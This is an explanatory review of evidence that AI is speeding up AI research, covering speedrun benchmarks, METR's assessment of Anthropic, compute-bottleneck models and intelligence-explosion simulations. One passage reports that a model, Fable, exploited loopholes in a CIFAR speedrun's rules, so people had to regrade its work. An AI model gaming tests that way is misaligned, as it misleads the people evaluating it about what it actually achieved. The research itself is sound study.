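In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that models struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. Agents had improved quickly by the time The Decoder published *METR introduces a new metric*, which noted that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company Prime Intellect has since tested newer models on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time and mainly allows changes to the optimiser. In its first experiment, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs, using some 14,000 chip-hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. But both agents relied on methods that people had published during the contest. When Prime Intellect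 required original ideas, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, tested 18 models without internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was by then 2,600. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap, compared with 54% for Opus 5, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days on eight chips, or at most about 1,700 chip-hours. That is far less compute than the agents used in May, although Prime Intellect continued only the most promising attempts, and Fable 5 may have learned some of the published methods in training.

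Again, no model found a fundamentally new method. Most models had similar ideas, and the best ones differed mainly in how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, which was sometimes caused by their own bug. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and returned to failed ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed. In 42 of roughly 100 runs, the agent discovered that running the same recipe twice with the same random seed gives slightly different results, because the chips are not deterministic. This noise is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on a shared seed can reveal smaller differences for the same compute. Several models changed their testing to take advantage of this.

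A test on image recognition also showed a large gap between model generations. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the fastest known training program, while Fable cut its time by 7.6%. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, so people had to regrade much of its work.

METR's low horizons therefore no longer describe the best models. Jaffe and Sherburn compared total costs on four TasteVal tasks, and Opus 5.5 got better results than the experts for less money throughout, so it had no expenditure horizon within the budgets they observed.

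### What might carry over to frontier research

All these tests favour AI in that someone else has chosen the problem, a program scores the answer, and feedback arrives quickly. AI systems still look weaker at choosing which problems to work on, which is a separate part of research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that people later published. The proposals resembled the papers in broad direction, but much less in their specific methods. Both studies treat human choices as the standard, though, so they would penalise a good idea that people had overlooked.

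TasteVal's small scale is a bigger problem for the compute question. An attempt uses 40 chip-hours, whereas Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B took about 770,000 times as many. TasteVal also scores each solution at the scale at which the researcher developed it, so it can show that an AI system needs fewer experiments, but not that the system can predict from small experiments what will work in a very large model. Sceptics who think near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck could therefore accept every TasteVal result without changing their view. A company could test that view by including AI systems in a randomised trial of small-scale experiments.

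The results suggest that good researchers still need compute. On TasteVal, 43% of attempts by Fable 5.1, the better researcher, were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. The last ten hours of chip time were therefore more useful to Fable 5.1.

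## What has been observed inside AI companies

TasteVal and the speedrun use so little compute that their results may not carry over to frontier research. Another approach is to look inside a company that already does much of its research with AI and see whether its models are improving faster than before. The most detailed public attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

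### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try those models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

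METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This material would help most in resolving the dispute over compute. For example, an estimate of software progress from a leading company's own records would avoid much of the guesswork of estimating it from released models.

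### A factor of about two

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view. METR also said a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

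Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. METR could place these unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the day most Anthropic employees got access. The later internal models also make it harder to argue, than it was with public models alone, that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model and that the underlying pace had not changed.

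The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models in the fit. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave a lower estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

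Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. All the estimates are above 1, but 1.1 is close to no change. The index alone is therefore good evidence of some acceleration but much weaker evidence of a doubling. METR also based its central estimate on the redacted evidence, which outsiders can't assess.

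### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup in progress. Anthropic's training runs could still have been getting larger, but if they grew no faster than before, they cannot explain the speedup. Most of it would then have to come from software.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

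According to Brinsa, another researcher said that coding up a single idea had once taken a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, but that with AI they could test many more. Here AI helps carry out the research, and people still direct it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly describes Claude as matching or outperforming skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but as much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

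Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, METR specifically saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over those twelve months, though this forecast is for a company that keeps buying chips.

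### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic formally defines dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve. Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarises the definition's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

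Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In April 2026, it described the effect of AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August, its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

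In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it doesn't add a second measurement to METR's, though it does show that the company takes acceleration seriously enough to tell investors about it.

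### From faster models to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimated the size of that speedup.

The first step separates software from training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the logarithms of their growth factors add. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency tenfold. In natural logarithms, that is 1.39 plus 2.30, or 3.69. Doubling the total gives 7.38. If training compute still contributes only 1.39, software must contribute 5.99, which is 2.6 times its old rate. If software efficiency instead grows threefold a year, the factor is about 3.3. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to 2 to 3 to allow for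 uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Cotra then assumes that research labour and experiment compute have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula. The pace of software progress therefore rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra calls this labour factor the uplift. An uplift of 4 means that each researcher works 4 times as fast, which is worth more than having 4 times as many researchers.

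The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more research. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift may have reached about 10 by now, but calls this very uncertain.

Jones's equation gives a rough idea of how fast the required uplift could rise. Research input must grow 2.5 times as fast as before to keep efficiency growing 2.5 times as fast. Suppose staff keep growing at their normal rate, by a factor of 2.4 a year, and research compute by a factor of 4. If staff and compute have equal weights, AI's uplift would have to grow about 30-fold a year to supply the rest. An uplift of 6.25 would be enough at the start, but it would have to reach 10 after about seven weeks and 15 after three months. Cotra's figure is therefore more consistent with an acceleration that built up gradually than with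 one that began abruptly a year ago. If the uplift stopped growing, the acceleration would fade.

The second step depends heavily on the assumed formula. The table shows the uplift needed for two speeds of software progress, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find, and the speed that two amounts of labour would produce. Every row assumes that compute stays on its previous path.

| Formula | Uplift for twice the pace | Uplift for three times the pace | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour |
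|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labour's weight 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 45 |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 4 | 9 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour's weight one third | 8 | 27 | 2.2 | 10 |
| Equal weights, ρ = −0.2 | 4.5 | 12 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Equal weights, ρ = −0.4 | 5.2 | 22 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

If researchers now work ten times as fast, compute is already dampening the effect a lot, because the pace of software progress has only doubled or tripled. But every row of the table is roughly consistent with these figures, so Anthropic's experience so far provides little evidence about whether there is a ceiling.

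Cotra's tenfold figure also isn't evidence for the dampening, because Cotra assumed the dampening to calculate it. To test the assumption, researchers need a separate measurement of how much faster Anthropic's staff have become.

### Staff reports and merged code

On average, Anthropic employees said in October that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra found this surprisingly close to the calculated uplift of 10. If the 12-fold speedup and a 2.5-fold increase in the pace of software progress were both right, labour's weight would be about 0.37 before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is compatible with staff's share of Anthropic's spending on staff and research compute, which was at most 41% in 2025.

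However, the reports came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, question framing and coarse answers. METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. In one trial, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, who may not make the same error, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on a poll.

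Thomas Kwa, also of METR, used a more objective measure in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI had not sped up anything else. Under these assumptions, a Cobb-Douglas formula combining code and other work gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

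That answer hardly changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers who code faster will move much of their time to other work. An eightfold rise in code then means that AI made coding about 23 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.75. With an elasticity of 3, researchers spend almost all their time coding, which has become only 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07. Kwa also considered that AI might speed up important code less than unimportant code, which lowered the range to 2.3 to 2.7.

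Lines of code are an imperfect measure of productivity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. AI systems may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may ask them for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. In METR's trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Correcting for that much verbosity would reduce Kwa's range to 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone, but noted that others at METR disagreed.

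Kwa converted the uplift into a pace of research using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. This helps explain how Anthropic could say in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's progress while its researchers were producing far more code.

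Kwa's 2.5 is far below the 10 or 12 from Cotra and the staff polls. Timing may explain some of the gap, since Anthropic's models improved between spring and October. Kwa's estimate also leaves out any help with thinking, planning and communication, but that help would have to be very large to close the gap. Even if code output had doubled again to 16 times the old level by October, a tenfold uplift in Kwa's formula would require researchers to do more than six times as much of their other work. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out experiments. Either AI helps with far more than code, or something besides labour has contributed to the acceleration.

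### The extra research compute

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 28 November 2026) suggests that research compute is the missing contribution to this acceleration. The post accepts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers more productive. But researchers with more ideas to test have more use for chips, so the company would have a strong incentive to buy more or move some over from other work.

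Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour. This makes an extra chip more valuable, and if the price per chip stays the same however many the company uses, the company should keep adding chips until its research compute has doubled too. The pace of progress then doubles. Labour alone would have multiplied it by 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by a further 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the increase comes from AI's labour and 45% from compute.

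Applying this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with 20% left for other causes. If labour had a weight of 0.41, the upper limit that Anthropic's spending suggests, AI's share would be about 33%.

The argument also lowers the uplift needed to double or triple the pace of software progress. If compute rises in step with labour, an uplift of 2 to 3 is enough, again before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is in the middle of that range. Tadepalli's explanation therefore fits the evidence from merged code better than Cotra's, but it fits the staff polls less well.

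Its weak point is the assumption that the marginal cost of research compute (the cost of one more unit) stays constant. Barlark reports that Tadepalli thinks this is probably false. A company that wants chips quickly may have to pay more for them, or take them away from training and paying customers. The more compute it moves, the more valuable the work it gives up. If the marginal cost rises in this way, research compute grows less than labour does, and more of the credit should go to AI.

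According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute. That 80% is a share of what AI and compute contributed together, so if other causes supplied a fifth of the acceleration, AI's share of the total would be about 64%. By the same formula, AI's share of the total returns to half if the marginal cost rises by 15% with each doubling. A modest rise in marginal cost would therefore overturn the claim that AI accounts for less than half, but not the broader claim that compute contributed substantially.

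Spending figures give another reason to doubt that research compute kept up fully. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year. Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025. If that spending would have quadrupled in a year anyway, doubling it again to match AI's uplift would bring it to about $33 billion. This would leave very little for serving customers, whose use of Anthropic's models was growing rapidly. If it would have tripled instead, the total would be about $25 billion, which is more plausible but still a very large share of the company's compute spending. Anthropic probably made some of the adjustment that Tadepalli describes, but not all of it.

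METR's public findings do not settle the matter. Ruling out faster growth in training compute does not show how fast research compute grew, as Tadepalli points out. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Even a completed check would not have isolated research compute, since compute for capabilities includes both experiments and training runs.

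Anthropic has since begun to publish information of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, including how a company allocates its compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. It also says Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company. Tadepalli's explanation depends on research compute having grown faster than it used to, so testing it would take a series of figures going back to before October 2025, rather than a single snapshot.

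Part of the disagreement is about what it means to attribute acceleration to AI. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, METR could reasonably count both the ideas and the chips as effects of AI. Tadepalli's division instead addresses how much of the acceleration would have remained if AI had improved but the company had been unable to add the chips. That case is closer to a software intelligence explosion.

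### Why growing compute hides the answer

Anthropic's acceleration counts against the most extreme version of the compute bottleneck hypothesis. In the forecasting model of Whitfill and colleagues, experiment compute is the only research input, so AI that helps researchers work faster has no effect on progress. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, that model is wrong. The model could still be right if research compute grew much faster than before and this growth, rather than AI, caused all of the acceleration.

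The acceleration would not necessarily continue on fixed hardware. Freezing hardware would remove the contribution of larger training runs, which is a fairly small loss in the example with fourfold growth in training compute and tenfold growth in software efficiency. Software alone would still raise effective compute 1.6 times as fast as software and hardware together did before the acceleration. But this assumes that software progress would continue at its new pace, and some of its gains may depend on the growing scale of training.

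Sustaining the pace would also become much harder. With research compute growing fourfold a year, AI's uplift had to grow about 30-fold a year to keep software progress at 2.5 times its old rate. If research compute stopped growing, the uplift would have to grow about 120-fold a year. That figure assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, in which labour can always make up for missing compute. If ρ were negative instead, sustaining the pace could eventually become impossible.

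The uplift also requires chips for inference. A company that is adding chips quickly can give its researchers more AI help without taking chips away from their experiments, but with a fixed number of chips, the two would compete. AI systems that choose experiments better, as the newest models do on TasteVal, would reduce this competition.

The ratio of labour to compute has not changed much either. If AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive over the past year, while their number grew by a factor of 2.4 and research compute grew fourfold, the ratio has risen about sixfold. With Kwa's productivity uplift of 2.5, it has risen only 1.5-fold. By comparison, full automation on fixed hardware could raise it a thousandfold or more.

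## Simulations that combine the estimates

No company has had a thousand times today's research labour per chip, so researchers simulate that situation by combining estimates of the returns to research, the supply of AI labour and the role of compute. The simulations can show which estimates most affect the outcome, but they do not make weak estimates more reliable.

### How much progress could fit into one year

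In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start from the moment when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold while hardware stays fixed. They use Jones's equation and a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour and experiment compute have about equal weight. The result depends mainly on the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software efficiency.

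The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes once the AI systems start work. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 times when asked for the total effect, and 28 times when asked about each source of improvement separately. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

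For r they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision, and raised it to about 4 to include gains in capability and post-training. They then cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer reach new scales where easy improvements remained. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits by the time AI does all the research.

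The cut from 4 to 3 is the most doubtful of these steps. Under Davidson and Houlden's formula, r should fall by half if experiment compute was growing as fast as research staff, and not at all if the number of useful experiments stayed level, which they think is roughly true of the largest and most important ones. Halving r at this step would have given a final median of about 0.8, and progress in the median case would slow from the start.

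The distance to the limits of training efficiency is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with about 10²⁴ for everything a human brain does while a person grows up and learns. They add possible gains from better data and from learning methods that a brain can't use. In total, efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with r falling steadily to zero as it does.

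Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. In 57% of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. They round these figures to 60% and 20%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace of software and hardware combined. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of progress on fixed hardware requires six years' worth of software progress.

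The initial speed-up explains much of this result. Fitting six years of software progress into one takes an average speed-up of 6, and 60% of the draws start at least that fast. Fitting twenty years into one takes an average speed-up of 20, and 17% start at least that fast. The one-year results are close to what they would be if every draw kept its initial pace, because the draws that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down. With every input at its median, the pace rises by only about 30% before it falls back. Acceleration matters more for short bursts. Only 21% of draws start fast enough to fit three years of progress into four months, but 41% end up doing so.

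Faster recent software progress would raise these percentages a little. If software improves tenfold a year and training compute grows fourfold, software accounts for about 62% of recent progress instead of half. Three years of overall progress would then require 4.8 years' worth of software progress, and 68% of the draws would start fast enough.

A compute bottleneck could lower them much more. The Cobb-Douglas formula puts no ceiling on the pace of research, but one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity implies a ceiling and the other does not. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, 900 times the labour would make progress only 4.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour would make it 5.7 times as fast. Without more or better experiments, three years of progress in one year would be impossible.

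### The time needed to train each new model

In the main simulation, the time it takes to train new models affects only the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden also tried a variant in which the length of a training run must halve each time the pace of software progress doubles. Each halving uses up one doubling of efficiency. In a typical accelerating case, the pace then doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five.

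Including retraining hardly changes the results. With retraining, 57% of simulations fit three years of progress into one year and 19% fit ten years into one, compared with 56% and 17% in matching simulations without it. Progress also slows down more gradually with retraining, because a company whose research is slowing can let training runs get longer and use efficiency gains to improve capability rather than to shorten training.

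Another variant simulates the years before full automation, with AI's contribution growing over five years. It gives a 59% chance for three years of progress and a 32% chance for ten. The ten-year figure is higher than in the earlier simulation, probably because this one starts further from the limits of software and uses a higher r.

The retraining variant allows training runs to get shorter without limit, and Ord examines what happens if they can't. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first loop takes three months and each later loop takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many loops fit into six months. If no loop can take less than two weeks, at most 26 fit into a year, and each adds only a finite amount.

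A minimum generation time would still allow extremely fast progress. If each two-week loop doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow 67 million-fold in a year, although the growth rate would no longer be rising. A longer minimum would limit progress more. Davidson and Houlden equate three years of progress on fixed hardware with 24 doublings of software, so a company that needed a month for each new model would have to achieve two doublings per model to make that much progress in a year.

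Ord thinks there is likely a minimum generation time. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around itself, but they improve only a small part of the whole and would soon run out of gains. Ord also warns that measurements over a few months can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. For example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is accelerating, but capability would never become infinite if that pattern continued. To make forecasting easier, Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

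### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

Davidson and Houlden begin after AI has taken over all research, while Tadepalli's simulation begins when people still do part of the work. It treats research as a large set of tasks and tracks two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the useful work AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute, which includes doing the same task better.

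Greater efficiency cannot replace capability, because the tasks that only people can do eventually hold up the rest. However much AI labour is available, research output cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour makes research at most 5.9 times as productive as people alone. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. Making AI cheaper to run brings output closer to the limit, but only greater capability raises the limit itself.

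Greater capability cannot replace efficiency either. With fixed hardware and no gains in efficiency, the amount of AI labour stays the same however many tasks AI can do. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 4,000 can never have more than the equivalent of 5,000. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of constant size makes slower and slower progress.

Each kind of improvement therefore has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion:

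efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research)

Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency returns is 1.07. To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. The times people took on METR's tasks show how work is spread between short and long tasks. From these, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

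The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clearly defined goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
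|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, which count as explosions in the simulation. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle in this model. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

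Tadepalli's central rate is about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Ho's best guess for training efficiency, 10 times a year, is above that range. The effect of a different rate is easy to calculate from Tadepalli's ranges for the other inputs.

| Efficiency progress, times a year | Share of draws that explode, approximately |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13% |
| 2.5 | 54% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 10 | 85% |

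Nearly all the change happens between rates of 2 and 3 times a year, so in this model, going from the old estimate of software progress to the new one would matter much less than going from 2.5 to 3. But the model's input is the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run, and the figure of 10 is for training. The price data measure running costs more directly and suggest a rate of about 3.

The simulation also leaves out training and experiment compute. If experiment compute had the same weight as research labour in a Cobb-Douglas formula, both returns would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. The capability estimate would exceed that threshold, but the efficiency estimate would be well below it. Both estimates would also be lower, because companies' compute has grown faster than their staff. Better data on running costs could therefore settle whether AI labour can grow fast enough, but not whether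 it could run enough experiments.

The model may also be too pessimistic. In the model, an AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. The model also always leaves some tasks to people, so it does not apply to the fully automated company that Davidson and Houlden simulate.

### How strongly better models speed up research

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the whole feedback loop is at present by multiplying three quantities:

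returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They set the returns to research at 1, because they take efficiency and research inputs to have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, and estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points. The product is therefore above 1 only if each point raises the natural log of research effort by more than 1/6.5, or 0.154.

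Their comparison figure of 0.09 comes from two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI coding help. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Dividing the natural log of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

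The two corrections to estimates of software progress affect this result in opposite directions. If software improved tenfold a year with the same growth in research inputs, the returns would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 0.073. The existing figure of 0.087 would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But that figure measures how much more productive people became, and people are only one input to research. If labour and compute have equal weight, a fourfold increase in labour productivity raises research effort only twofold, and 0.087 becomes 0.043. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very probably too high.

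An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase, since better models have probably added more to research than earlier ones. Research inputs have also changed quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so growth rates from earlier years may no longer apply to the loop.

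Even a loop that is strong enough now could weaken later. Suppose two steps in training a model cost the same, and AI finds ways to make only one of them cheaper. Cutting the cost of that step to a hundredth makes the whole process just under twice as efficient, and cutting it further would add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also consider that AI progress might accelerate mainly on tasks with easily checked answers, including much of AI research, while AI's usefulness to the wider economy grows more slowly.

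In a note for METR, two members of the team, Cunningham and Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any possible bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Research that cannot be divided

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling every input to research does not necessarily double its output. A factory with twice the inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of a discovery is mostly worthless. To benefit from more researchers, a company has to divide the work, coordinate it and recombine the results. Trammell considers the ability to do this a missing parameter in models of technological progress.

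Jones's equation partly accounts for duplicated work through λ, but it assumes that adding researchers always speeds up progress. If researchers can work on only a few parts of a problem at once, progress has a maximum speed. This limit would affect the feedback loop much as scarce compute does. Acceleration would end once AI researchers were plentiful, even if the company had all the chips it needed.

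Faster thinking would help more than extra copies of AI researchers. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, progress is 7.7 times as fast with 900 times as many researchers working at human speed, and 15 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast. But faster thinking cannot shorten an experiment that takes a week to run. Nobody has measured how finely AI research can be divided, so the likely limit on the speed-up from adding researchers is unknown.

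### When hardware and the economy can grow

A weak software feedback loop can still be part of a stronger one if hardware does not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which automated research creates two kinds of feedback. First, discoveries in one field help research in others, as when AI researchers design better chips that can run more AI researchers. Second, higher economic output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if their combined effect is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

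Several weak feedback loops can together make progress accelerate. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each doubling of research produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of hardware performance. Neither field could sustain acceleration by itself. But the amount of AI labour depends on both, so it doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of research, and progress accelerates.

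Davidson and colleagues simulated full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors, using a model calibrated to trends in AI progress. The simulation reached a singularity within six years. They found that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This explosion is slower than the bursts that Davidson and Houlden simulate, but it does not require r to be above 1 for software.

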